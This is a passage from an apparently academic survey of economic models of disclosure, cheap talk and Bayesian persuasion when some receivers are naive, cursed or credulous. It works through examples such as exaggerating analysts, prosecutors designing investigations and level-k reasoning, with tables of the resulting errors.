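
| | Mixed audience, share α fully cursed | Everyone χ-cursed |
|---|---|---|
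| α or χ = 0.5 | 50% accept bad offers | Nobody does |
| α or χ = 0.8 | 80% accept bad offers | Everyone does |

When receivers make a yes-or-no choice, the sender needs their beliefs to reach a threshold, and how far they exceed it does not matter. A moderate mistake shared by all receivers may therefore be harmless, but if the same average mistake is concentrated in half of them, that half is misled. The effect also depends on where the threshold lies. If receivers accept only when they expect t to be at least 0.6, even a fully cursed receiver refuses after silence and makes no wrong choices.

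### Receivers who understand part of the pattern

Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium (2005) offers another way to describe partial understanding. A player sorts the situations other people face into classes. He knows how people behave on average in each class but assumes they behave that way in every situation in the class. Eyster and Rabin explain that Jehiel and Koessler applied this idea to private information by grouping types into classes. Putting all types into one class gives fully cursed equilibrium.

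Finer classes restore part of the unravelling. Suppose all receivers in the uniform example put types below 1/2 in one class and types above 1/2 in another. They learn that only types in the lower class are ever silent, but they think all types in that class are equally likely to be. They therefore guess 1/4 after silence, and types below 1/4 stay silent, whereas with a single class all types below 1/2 would. With n classes of equal width the threshold is 1/(2n), so silence becomes rarer as n grows.

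### Vague but true statements

Senders often have more options than full proof or silence. A college ranked tenth can call itself a "top 10" college. A wine labelled only "France" probably does not come from Bordeaux, and researchers may write "significant at the 5 percent level" when a result only just passes the test. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) use these examples in *Spin Doctors* to introduce a model of vague disclosure from Hagenbach and Koessler (2017), *Simple versus rich language in disclosure games*. An informed sender with simple language, which Deversi and colleagues call precise, can prove the exact type or say nothing, while one with rich language, which they call flexible, can name any interval that contains the true type.

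Suppose types are again uniform on [0, 1] and the sender reports that the type lies in the interval [a, b]. A naive receiver treats every value in the interval as equally likely, so he guesses the midpoint. This reading is fully cursed because it ignores why the sender chose that interval. A sophisticated receiver guesses a, the lowest type that could have made the statement.

Raising b raises the naive guess and does not affect the sophisticated one, so the sender should set b to 1. Raising a raises both guesses, but the interval must contain the truth, so a can be no higher than t. The best statement for a sender of type t is therefore [t, 1]. The sophisticated receiver correctly infers t, and the naive receiver guesses (t + 1)/2. For example, the seller of a product of quality 0.2 says its quality is "at least 0.2", and a naive buyer guesses 0.6.

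This strategy does not depend on α. Even one naive receiver in a large audience makes reporting [t, 1] strictly better than reporting t, and sophisticated receivers learn t from either statement. With precise language, however, only a few low types stay silent when the naive share is small.

Vague language is worse than precise language for the naive receiver. Under precise language he misjudges only silent types, which he overrates by 1/2 − t, and his average error is r(1 − r)/2, which is at most 1/8. Under vague language he overrates every type below 1 by (1 − t)/2, and his average error is 1/4. The sophisticated receiver does better under vague language, where her average error is zero. Under precise language it is r²/4, because silence leaves her unsure of the type.

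| Naive share α | Naive: precise / vague | Sophisticated: precise / vague | Whole audience: precise / vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.041 / 0.250 | 0.002 / 0 | 0.006 / 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.111 / 0.250 | 0.028 / 0 | 0.069 / 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.125 / 0.250 | 0.056 / 0 | 0.118 / 0.225 |

The audience as a whole is more accurate under precise language than under vague language for every α above zero. Sophisticated receivers make sizeable errors only when many types are silent, which happens only when few receivers are sophisticated. Naive receivers contribute at most α/8 to the audience's average error. Sophisticated receivers contribute (1 − α)r²/4, which is less than α/8 because r is at most α and at most 1/2. The total is therefore below α/4, the average error under vague language. Deversi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the six equally likely types in their laboratory experiment,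 where senders' most common messages closely matched the predicted intervals.

The sender prefers vague language. With α = 1/2, it raises the average guess across the whole audience from 0.556 under precise language to 0.625. Hagenbach and Koessler also allow for senders who may not know the state, so a sender may be silent without hiding anything. They too find that informed senders and sophisticated receivers do better with rich language, while naive receivers do better with simple language.

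Some institutions already require precision. Deversi and colleagues cite Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main product tester, which gives each product both an exact mark and a verbal category such as "very good". A firm may not advertise the category without the mark. Some scientific journals require exact p-values. Such rules help naive readers most, but they can lead some senders to say nothing instead of making a vague statement.

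The model protects naive receivers by allowing the sender to report only intervals. If a sender of type 0.2 could name any set containing the truth, she could say "either exactly 0.2 or somewhere above 0.95". A receiver who mechanically applied the prior to that set would guess about 0.975. Deversi and colleagues note that such statements are rare in practice, presumably because they would make even naive people suspicious. How naive a person is may therefore depend on how odd the message sounds, which a fixed α does not capture.

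### Costly signals

A sender who cannot prove her type can sometimes still signal it by doing something costly, as a job applicant does by getting a degree. A cursed receiver learns too little from such signals, just as he learns too little from silence. If he is fully cursed, the sender has no reason to signal, but Eyster and Rabin show that moderate cursedness can make signalling work where it would otherwise fail.

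Suppose a sender is equally likely to be good or bad, and her benefit is the probability the receiver assigns to her being good. A signal costs a good sender 0.3 and a bad one 0.6. If only good senders signalled, a sophisticated receiver's belief would be 1 after a signal and 0 without one. A bad sender would then signal too, since she would gain 1 at a cost of 0.6, so the signal could not separate the two types. A χ-cursed receiver's belief would be 1 − χ/2 after a signal and χ/2 without one, a difference of only 1 − χ. When χ is between 0.4 and 0.7, this difference is larger than a good sender's cost but smaller than a bad sender's, so only good senders gain from signalling.

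Cursed equilibrium has a weakness in games like this, where one player moves after seeing what another has done. It assumes that each player chooses a complete plan at the start, and it does not model how beliefs change during the game. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, extend it to games with several stages. After each action, a player's new belief is χ times his previous belief plus (1 − χ) times the correct update of that belief. The probability he assigns to a type therefore never falls below χ times its previous value.

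This lower bound also applies after actions that nobody was expected to take, where ordinary theory often permits almost any belief. In an example from the 2023 version of the paper, the sender is the first type with probability 1/4 and the second type with probability 3/4. In one equilibrium, both types send message B because the receiver would respond to message A in a way that hurts them. The receiver would respond that way only if they believed, after seeing A, that the first type was at least 1/3 likely. Under the new rule, the receiver must assign the second type a probability of at least 3χ/4, which leaves at most 1 − 3χ/4 for the first. When χ exceeds 8/9, this maximum is below 1/3 and the equilibrium disappears. In the original version of cursed equilibrium, it survives for every χ.

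The same version of the paper uses the concept to explain a puzzle in two signalling games that Brandts and Holt ran in 1993. Standard theory predicts the same behaviour in both games, but in later rounds one type of sender chose a certain message 97% of the time in one game and never in the other. A receiver who ignores what messages imply about the sender would respond the same way to either message. Facing such a receiver, this type of sender does better with one message in the first game and the other message in the second. Cursed sequential equilibrium predicts this difference when χ is above 2/3.

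Lin and Tan (2025), in *Cursed Job Market Signaling*, apply the idea to workers who get an education only to show employers that they are able. If employers pay what they expect a worker to produce, and only able workers get the education, cursedness shrinks the wage gap between the two groups to 1 − χ times its usual size. Less able workers then have less to gain from imitating the able ones, so a shorter education is enough to deter them. For any χ below 1, employers can still tell the two types apart and workers waste less effort on signalling, but at χ = 1 signalling stops.

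In Cohen and Li's *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), people mainly misjudge actions they have not observed, such as a rival's simultaneous or future move. In the purest form of the model, a receiver who sees that a sender is silent draws the correct conclusion. But as Fong and colleagues point out, a fully cursed sender expects the receiver to respond the same way to an unexpected message as to the usual one. If silence is the norm, the sender therefore sees no gain in disclosing, and unravelling can fail. A second parameter allows people to neglect some of what observed actions imply. In an experiment by Deversi and colleagues, receivers who saw that a sender had disclosed nothing still overestimated the sender's type on average, which suggests that disclosure models need this kind of neglect.

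## What happens when some listeners believe claims that cannot be checked?

A sender who must prove her claims can hide facts but cannot invent them. Many claims, however, come without proof. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, gives the example of Henry Blodget, who rated internet stocks for the bank Merrill Lynch on a scale from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. He rated one marketing firm while the bank was pursuing its business. The firm's stock fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and Blodget disparaged it in an e-mail to fellow analysts, but its public rating stayed at 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run. Investors could not verify such a rating and could only allow for the analyst's motives. Kartik and colleagues cite evidence that investors differ in how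 they respond to the same recommendation.

### Free claims among sophisticated players

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982. The sender knows the state t and sends a message m, and the receiver then takes an action. The receiver wants the action to equal t, while the sender wants it to equal t + b, where b is a positive bias known to both. Each player loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action that player wanted. The message itself has no direct effect on either player's loss.

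Exact reports cannot persist in this model if the receiver is sophisticated. If she believed every message, the sender would report t + b. If she subtracted b to correct for this, the sender would report t + 2b, and so on.

Vague reports can be credible. Let the state be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let b = 0.1. Suppose the sender says "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver responds with the average state in each group, 0.15 or 0.65. At t = 0.3 the sender would like an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so she is indifferent. She prefers to say "low" in lower states and "high" in higher ones, so she never gains by lying. The "high" group has to be wider because, if the groups were equal, a sender just below the boundary would say "high".

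In general, the boundary lies at 1/2 − 2b, so once b reaches 1/4 the "low" group disappears and the sender conveys nothing. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) summarise the general result in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*. Each bias has a maximum number of groups, which is two when b = 0.1, and an equilibrium exists for every number from one up to that maximum. With one group the message is uninformative, which economists call babbling.

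The receiver's mean squared error is then 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she heard nothing. Her actions are still right on average.

### Why the sender adds b/α

Ottaviani and Squintani, and also Kartik and colleagues, add credulous receivers to this model. When the message is m, a share α of the audience takes the action m, and the rest are sophisticated. Suppose for now that the state has no upper limit, as when the sender forecasts a share price.

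Take first a sender who cares about the average response of a whole market.

- If sophisticated receivers can work out t from the message, they take the action t.
- Credulous receivers take the action m, so the average action is (1 − α)t + αm.
- The sender wants this average to be t + b. Solving for m gives m = t + b/α.
- Sophisticated receivers know α and b, so they subtract b/α from the message and do recover t.

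The sender has no reason to change her message, because she already gets the average response she wants in every state. Sophisticated receivers act correctly, so the whole distortion in that average comes from credulous receivers. The fewer of them there are, the further she has to mislead each one.

The same formula holds for a sender who faces one receiver, credulous with probability α. Let the usual exaggeration be k, and suppose the sender considers adding a little more, ε. A sophisticated receiver would subtract k and act at t + ε, and a credulous one would act at t + k + ε. The sender's expected loss is

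(1 − α)(ε − b)² + α(k + ε − b)².

In equilibrium ε = 0 must minimise this loss. Setting the derivative to zero at ε = 0 gives (1 − α)b = α(k − b). The left side is the sender's gain from raising a sophisticated receiver's action towards t + b. The right side is her loss from further raising a credulous receiver's action, which is already higher than she wants. Solving gives k = b/α. The sender's expected loss is b²(1/α − 1), which is positive when α < 1 but falls as credulity becomes more common.

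With b = 0.1 the results are as follows.

| Share of credulous receivers α | Exaggeration b/α | Average error of the whole audience | Mean squared error of the whole audience | Loss of a sender facing one receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The average error is always b, but as α falls it is concentrated in fewer people, so the mean squared error rises as b²/α.

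Discounting messages by a rule of thumb need not help receivers. Kartik and colleagues include partly naive receivers, who apply a fixed discount rule instead of working out what the sender does. In the market version, the sender inflates her message until these receivers believe t + b/α after their discount, so if they all subtract 0.3, she adds another 0.3.

Credulous receivers affect the sender much as a penalty for lying would. Kartik and colleagues also study an audience whose members are all sophisticated, with a sender who loses k(m − t)² when she sends message m in state t. If the lowest state is zero, she reports that state truthfully, and her exaggeration approaches b/k as the state rises. In both models, further exaggeration hurts the sender once the message is inflated enough, so the message can reveal the state exactly.

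### What this implies for educating listeners

Suppose half the audience is credulous and a campaign teaches half of those people to be sophisticated, so the credulous share α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The sender's exaggeration doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The newly sophisticated people no longer make any error, but the squared error of those who are still credulous rises from 0.04 to 0.16, and the average for the whole audience rises from 0.02 to 0.04.

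The harm comes from how the sender responds to the campaign. If she did not notice it and kept adding 0.2, the average squared error would fall to 0.01. The prediction is therefore more plausible for a firm that studies its customers than for a sender who knows little about her audience.

Reducing the bias avoids this side effect. With α still at 0.5, halving b to 0.05 cuts the average squared error from 0.02 to 0.005. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore favour measures such as cutting experts' ties to the interest groups that sponsor them.

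Kartik and colleagues apply the argument to "Chinese walls", which separate a bank's research from its investment banking. If all investors were sophisticated, a bank would want a wall, because its bias would only make its research less informative. If some investors are credulous and the bank cares about the average response, it already gets the response it wants and has no reason to build one. Requiring walls by law would protect credulous investors, while sophisticated investors can decode the research with or without a wall.

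### When the scale has a top

A sender can exaggerate by b/α only if the scale has enough room above the truth. If everyone knows that the state lies between 0 and 1, a sender who wants to add 0.2 cannot do so at 0.9. Ottaviani and Squintani construct an equilibrium for this case, with all states equally likely. The sender still reports t + b/α in low states, and in high states she makes claims at or near the top of the scale. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, her reports reveal the exact state up to 0.76, and she reports 1 for all higher states. Their formulas give the following mean squared errors for other values of α. The first row shows the two-group equilibrium described earlier.

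| Share of credulous receivers α | States revealed exactly | Credulous receivers' error | Sophisticated receivers' error | Whole audience's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | – | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 25% | 0 to 0.60 | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0 to 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 100% | 0 to 0.90 | 0.009 | – | 0.009 |

Ottaviani and Squintani prove that in this equilibrium both credulous and sophisticated receivers do better when more of the audience is credulous. Educating some of the audience therefore harms sophisticated receivers too, because the sender reaches the highest available claim sooner and reveals fewer states. They also show that a wholly credulous audience does better than a wholly sophisticated one. A credulous audience in effect lets the sender choose the action, and an action that is 0.1 too high is usually closer to the truth than the average of a wide group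 of states.

The top of the scale matters less when the range of states is wide. If states run from 0 to 10, with b and α still at 0.1 and 0.5, the sender reveals every state up to 9.76. A wider range helps sophisticated receivers, because a larger proportion of states is revealed exactly, but hurts credulous ones, who are misled by the full b/α more often.

This equilibrium depends on a questionable assumption about low messages. With α = 0.5 the sender never sends a message below 0.2, so Ottaviani and Squintani have to specify how a sophisticated receiver would interpret one. They assume that she would infer the highest possible state. If she sensibly took a message of 0.1 to mean a state of zero, a sender in that state would prefer it to 0.2, because the sender's expected loss would fall from 0.01 to 0.005. Zhou (2022), in *Cheap Talk and Advertising with Naive Receivers*, also finds beliefs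 like the one they assume unconvincing.

Vague talk can also occur in equilibrium. Ottaviani and Squintani show that when α is small, every outcome of the original cheap-talk model remains possible. But those equilibria also depend on odd beliefs, since a receiver who hears a slightly lower number than usual must conclude that the state is higher than usual. The revealing equilibrium avoids this problem when states are unbounded in both directions, because the sender then uses every message.

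### Level-k reasoning

The sophisticated receivers in these models know α and solve for the sender's equilibrium strategy. Level-k models instead assume that people reason only a few steps. At level 0, the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes the sender. A level-1 sender responds optimally to a level-0 receiver, and a level-1 receiver responds optimally to a level-1 sender. Higher levels follow the same pattern.

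| Level | Sender's message | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | t | m |
| 1 | t + b | m − b |
| 2 | t + 2b | m − 2b |
| 3 | t + 3b | m − 3b |

When a level-k sender meets a level-j receiver, the receiver's action is t + (k − j)b. If both are at the same level, he chooses t, the action that matches the truth. If he is one level behind, he chooses t + b, which is what the sender wants. If he is one level ahead, he discounts her message too much and chooses t − b. Nobody makes this last mistake in the models with a share α of naive receivers.

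A sender's messages alone may not be enough to tell which model fits her. With b = 0.1, a level-2 sender, who believes that every receiver subtracts 0.1, adds 0.2. A sophisticated sender who knows that half her audience is credulous also adds 0.2.

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, used this kind of reasoning to explain lies about plans. Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, then landed in Normandy. Because the two sides' interests were directly opposed, standard theory predicts that the Germans would have ignored the display. In Crawford's model, each side is either sophisticated or reasons at a fixed level. If sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that deceives the most common kind of receiver. If they are common, the outcome is the same as if nobody could send a message,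 so lying brings no advantage. As sophistication spreads, lies can therefore become useless between enemies, but exaggerations can grow when a sender and receivers have partly shared interests.

A true signal can also mislead someone who reasons too far ahead. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights fires on the road where he is waiting in ambush. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught. Crawford suggests that Kongming was reasoning at level 3 and Cao Cao at level 2.

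In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006), Cai and Wang looked for these levels in the laboratory. The sender saw one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and reported one of them to the receiver, who chose an action from 1 to 9. In the treatment with the largest bias, 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, and the receiver should always choose 5.

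Because the scale is short, the sequence of levels ends early. A level-1 sender adds 4 where she can, so she reports 5, 7, 9, 9 and 9 for the five states. A level-1 receiver chooses 3 after a report of 7, but after a report of 9 he chooses 7, the average of the three states in which she reports 9. A level-2 sender always reports 9, so a level-2 receiver learns nothing and always chooses 5, as in the babbling equilibrium.

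In the experiment, messages had a correlation of 0.39 with the state and 0.54 with the receiver's action, although the theory predicts zero for both. Cai and Wang call this "overcommunication". They classified 32 people by their choices over 31 rounds. As senders, two were at level 0, eight at level 1 and ten at level 2, four responded optimally to how receivers actually behaved, and eight fitted no type. These counts overstate the evidence for distinct levels, because the higher types make nearly the same choices in this game. A model in which people have correct beliefs but make random errors also reproduces much of the pattern.

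### Cursed and credulous receivers

A credulous receiver believes a claim that cannot be checked, while a fully cursed one ignores it because he sees no connection between what the sender says and what she knows. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the sender says it is 0.9. The credulous receiver believes it is 0.9, and the cursed one keeps his prior average of 0.5. If she proved that the state was 0.9, both would believe it.

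Level-k reasoning can produce either kind of receiver, depending on how level 0 is assumed to behave. Crawford describes versions in which level 0 chooses at random. A level-1 player then learns nothing from what others do and keeps his prior, as a fully cursed player would. Cai and Wang point out that this assumption doesn't work for communication. A sender who picks messages at random is already babbling, so higher levels would have nothing to respond to. Crawford argues for a truthful level 0 on the grounds that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first try to understand its literal meaning and only then consider the sender's motives.

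A sender cannot influence a fully cursed receiver with free claims, so she has no reason to exaggerate to him. Partly cursed receivers can make her messages more informative. If every receiver has cursedness χ, giving weight χ to the prior and 1 − χ to the correct posterior, the boundary between "low" and "high" moves from 1/2 − 2b to 1/2 − 2b/(1 + χ). With b = 0.1 and χ = 0.5, it rises from 0.30 to 0.37, and the receivers respond with 0.34 and 0.59. Admitting to a low state now hurts the sender less, because receivers lower their guess by less than they should. They underuse the message, but their guesses still have the correct average of 0.5.

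A cursed receiver is therefore more exposed when senders can prove things, and a credulous one when they can prove nothing.

### Paying to make receivers credulous

In Zhou's model, the sender chooses α, the share of credulous receivers, by spending c(α), for example on persuasive advertising. The cost rises ever more steeply with α and becomes infinite before α reaches 1. If she spends nothing, all receivers are sophisticated.

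Suppose first that receivers can see how many of them she has made credulous, and that states have no upper limit. If she reports t + b/α, her total loss is

b²(1 − α)/α + c(α).

The sender spends on advertising until the marginal cost c′(α) equals b²/α², the marginal benefit of having more credulous receivers. She must also prefer this to spending nothing. Sophisticated receivers can discourage her from spending nothing by responding as if the state were zero, the lowest possible. She would then lose at least b², so her total loss when she advertises must not exceed b². Because advertising is costly, she can meet this condition only if more than half the audience ends up credulous.

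When these conditions hold, sophisticated receivers learn the state exactly, which they could not do if the sender could not make anyone credulous. Zhou concludes that deceptive advertising need not hurt consumers who can see the effort behind it. It still hurts credulous receivers, who choose actions that are too high, by 0.125 when b = 0.1 and α = 0.8.

If receivers cannot see α, the share of them who are credulous, full revelation is impossible. Suppose they expect α = 0.8, so that sophisticated receivers subtract 0.125 from every message. The sender could secretly spend nothing on advertising, leaving no credulous receivers, and report t + 0.225 when the state is t. Everyone would subtract 0.125 and act at t + 0.1, as she wants, and she would save the advertising cost. Sophisticated receivers foresee this and stop trusting exact claims, so at best the sender can tell them which broad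 group the state belongs to. Zhou suggests that such imprecise communication is more likely with embedded advertising, or when consumers don't know where else an advertisement has appeared and so cannot judge how many people it has deceived.

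## Which experiment does a sender commit to when receivers misread the results?

When a sender commits to an experiment, naive receivers have no hidden strategy to overlook, but they can still misread the results. A receiver may use the wrong error rates, for example by trusting a test as if it never incriminated an innocent person. He may also start from a wrong prior, or change his beliefs by too much or too little.

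### The prosecutor's best experiment

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. An investigation that revealed nothing would never lead to a conviction, and one that revealed everything would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can raise the conviction rate to 60% with an investigation that incriminates all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones.

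If the judge reads the results correctly, no experiment can make her convict more than 60% of defendants. She convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30% of defendants are. The experiment that reaches this limit doesn't help her, because she gets the verdict right 70% of the time, as she would by acquitting everyone.

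Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's posterior. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the posterior is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The sender can split the prior into any set of posteriors that average back to it, so she can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph. The highest payoffs she can reach form the concave envelope, the smallest concave function that is never below the graph. For the prosecutor, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, so her highest expected payoff at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

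### Judges who believe the label

The next example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the prosecutor presents the same case to many judges. A share α of them are naive and believe any report labelled "guilty", as if the investigation never incriminated an innocent person. The rest interpret the report using the investigation's true error rates.

If the prosecutor has only one "guilty" label, she can keep the standard experiment, and all the judges convict 60% of the time. Or she can report "guilty" for more innocent defendants, but the sophisticated judges then stop convicting. She then does best by always reporting "guilty", which only the naive judges believe, so the conviction rate is α. She therefore switches once α exceeds 0.6.

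With two "guilty" labels, the prosecutor can exploit naive judges without losing convictions from sophisticated ones. She attaches the first label to every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and all the judges convict. She attaches the second to the remaining innocent defendants, who make up 40% of all defendants. Sophisticated judges know that the second label means innocence and acquit, but naive judges take it at face value and convict. Her conviction rate is 0.6 + 0.4α, where α is the share of naive judges. This is the highest possible rate, since sophisticated judges never convict more than 60% of the time and naive judges now always convict.

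| Share of naive judges α | Convictions: one label / two labels | Naive judges' correct verdicts: one label / two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% / 72% | 70% / 30% |
| 50% | 60% / 80% | 70% / 30% |
| 80% | 80% / 92% | 30% / 30% |

With one label, sophisticated judges protect naive ones as long as at least 40% of the audience is sophisticated. The second label removes this protection, even if only a few judges are naive. A firm could do the same by putting a certificate from a demanding test on some products and a similar-looking but meaningless badge on others. Allowing only one label would restore the protection, as long as α was no higher than 0.6. Sophisticated judges are right 70% of the time in every case.

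### Judges who give a result the wrong weight

Other judges understand that a report of guilt is only partial evidence but misjudge its strength. Suppose a judge moves only a fraction w of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. He convicts when his own belief reaches 0.5, so the correct posterior must reach

0.3 + (0.5 − 0.3) / w,

which is a case of a formula in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*. With w = 2/3, this cutoff is 0.6. The prosecutor must then provide better evidence, and her best experiment incriminates only 2/7 of the innocent. The judge convicts 50% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases. Every defendant he acquits is innocent, so 80% of his verdicts are correct.

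De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, also consider a judge who neglects base rates, giving the prior too little weight. They cite studies that found this error among real judges. In a common model of it, the judge raises the prior odds to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. The prior odds of guilt here are 3 to 7, or 0.43. A judge who takes their square root starts from odds of 0.65 and convicts when the correct posterior is only about 0.4.

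For every judge, the prosecutor incriminates all the guilty defendants and adds innocent ones until the guilty share of the incriminated group falls to that judge's cutoff. The conviction rate is therefore 0.3 divided by the cutoff, and every mistake is a wrongful conviction.

| How the judge reads the result | Correct posterior needed to convict | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
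| Takes the square root of the prior odds | 0.40 | 76% | 54% |
| Moves a third too far (w = 4/3) | 0.45 | 67% | 63% |
| Correctly (w = 1) | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| Moves two-thirds of the way | 0.60 | 50% | 80% |
| Moves half-way | 0.70 | 43% | 87% |
| Moves two-sevenths of the way | 1.00 | 30% | 100% |
| Moves less than two-sevenths of the way | none is enough | 0% | 70% |

The two judges who are too easily convinced do worse than if they had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone. Judges who are too hard to convince do better than a judge who makes no mistake, because the prosecutor has to adapt her experiment to them. If the experiment were fixed, reading it correctly would be best. The advantage of being hard to convince disappears abruptly when w falls below 2/7, since even proof of guilt then fails to persuade the judge.

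If the state can take many values, a receiver can lose some of this advantage gradually. In an example from de Clippel and Zhang, a firm chooses how much a consumer learns about the quality of a product. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the consumer's alternative is worth 0.6. If he reads the evidence correctly, the firm recommends every product above 0.2. The recommended products are worth 0.6 on average, so he gains nothing from the advice. If he moves only a third of the way from his prior mean of 0.5 to the correct expected quality, he buys only when the correct figure is at least 0.8. The firm must then recommend only products above 0.6, which are exactly the ones worth buying. His average payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.68, although he thinks the recommended products are only just worth having. If he gives the evidence still less weight, he misses some good products,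 and when the weight falls below a fifth he never buys.

De Clippel and Zhang find that a bias in favour of the product always hurts the consumer in this example, because it lets the firm recommend worse products.

### When the concave envelope still works

Given the prior, the belief of each judge in the last table depends only on the correct posterior. De Clippel and Zhang call such errors systematic distortions and show that the concave-envelope method still works for them. As before, the graph plots the sender's payoff against the correct posterior, but at each point the receiver takes the action that is best given his distorted belief. For the judge with w = 2/3, the step in the graph moves from 0.5 to 0.6. The envelope's height at the prior falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the conviction rate found above.

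They also prove that an error qualifies if and only if the receiver's belief after a result depends only on the relative probabilities of that result in the different states. If "guilty" is twice as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, it must have the same effect whether those probabilities are 80% and 40% or 20% and 10%. The name of the result and the other possible results must make no difference. Under-reading, base-rate neglect and using the wrong prior all meet this condition. The judges who believe any "guilty" label don't, because they respond to the label itself. Nor do people who ignore a report with too many possible results, or people who neglect the correlation between several signals.

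With a Bayesian receiver, the sender never needs more results than there are actions, because she can merge all the results that lead to the same action into one recommendation. When receivers misread the results, this shortcut may fail even if the method works. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to have committed a crime alone, committed it with an accomplice or be innocent, and a judge convicts if the probability of innocence is at most 25%. The investigation reports "acted alone" in the first case and "had an accomplice" in the second. If the defendant is innocent, it gives each report half the time.

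The correct probability of innocence after either report is one-third, so a Bayesian judge acquits. A judge who overreacts by squaring the probability of the report in each state puts the probability of innocence at 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 20% and convicts after either report. But if the prosecutor merges the two reports into "guilty", this judge acquits too, because he recognizes that a report that appears in every case is uninformative. De Clippel and Zhang show that merging is always safe for the sender if the distortion maps straight lines of beliefs to straight lines, as under-reading does. For any systematic distortion, the sender needs no more results than there are states.

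Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, proves that, for a broad class of distortions, the sender can ignore the option of releasing information in steps only if the receiver reaches the same belief whether results arrive together or one by one.

### Which receivers a sender prefers

Any sender does best with a receiver who adopts whatever belief she suggests and, in de Clippel and Zhang's account, worst with one who never changes his mind. Between these extremes, a sender who wants the same action in every state does better with a receiver who underreacts less to the results. This no longer holds if the sender also cares about the state.

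In one of their examples, an employee called Abe investigates a new venture that is equally likely to be good or bad. His manager can assign it to him, to his colleague Bob or to nobody. Running it is worth 1 to Abe if the venture is good and −2 if it is bad. Gains and losses are both larger if Bob runs it, and the manager prefers him once the probability that the venture is good exceeds 4/5. Abe therefore wants to give the manager news that is good, but not so good that Bob gets the job.

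When the manager reads results correctly, the sender produces a favourable report that is right 4/5 of the time, and his expected payoff is 0.25. If she moves only nine-tenths of the way to the correct posterior, his favourable report can be right 5/6 of the time without making her choose Bob, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30. De Clippel and Zhang prove that for any two different distortions under which different correct posteriors lead to different beliefs, some sender prefers the first and another prefers the second.

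A sender may also be unsure how the receiver reads results. De Clippel and Zhang show that she can then average her payoff over the possible distortions and take the concave envelope of the average. Suppose some judges read reports correctly and the others move only two-thirds of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. If the prosecutor aims for a correct posterior of 0.5, she persuades only the first group, 60% of the time. If she aims for 0.6, she persuades everyone 50% of the time. She prefers the weaker evidence only if more than 5/6 of the judges read correctly. Otherwise, she gives all the judges the stronger evidence because some under-read it, and even those who read it correctly benefit, reaching the right verdict 80% of the time.

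If the sender can't assign probabilities to the receiver's possible beliefs, she may want an experiment that works for every belief within some distance of the correct one. For a distance of 0.05, she aims for a posterior of 0.55 and gets convictions in 54.5% of cases.

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* studies a sender who can learn w by watching the receiver's choices over many rounds. Evidence that is slightly too weak hurts her far more than evidence that is slightly too strong. If the true cutoff is 0.6 and she aims for 0.65, the conviction rate falls from 50% to 46%, but if she aims for 0.59, it falls to zero. She should therefore begin with evidence that is stronger than necessary and weaken it in small steps. With the best method, her total loss over T rounds grows in proportion to log log T, whereas repeatedly testing the middle of the range of possible weights guarantees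 only a loss proportional to log T.

### A mistaken prior can help or harm

Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, give an example of a receiver with a wrong prior. A company wants to continue a project if it is profitable. It asks a consultant, who wants the project to continue if it is sustainable. Each gets 1 if the decision suits their own aim and 0 otherwise. The company knows how common profitable projects and sustainable projects are, but wrongly treats profitability and sustainability as independent.

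| Project | True probability | The naive company's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable, loss-making | 50% | 45.5% |
| Unsustainable, profitable | 15% | 19.5% |
| Sustainable, loss-making | 20% | 24.5% |
| Sustainable, profitable | 15% | 10.5% |

Without advice, the company would terminate the project and be right 70% of the time. If the company knows the true probabilities, the consultant can recommend continuing every sustainable project, including the loss-making ones. To make her recommendations credible, she must also recommend a third of the projects that are profitable but unsustainable, so that half of the recommended projects are profitable. The consultant gets the decision she wants 95% of the time, and the company is still right 70% of the time.

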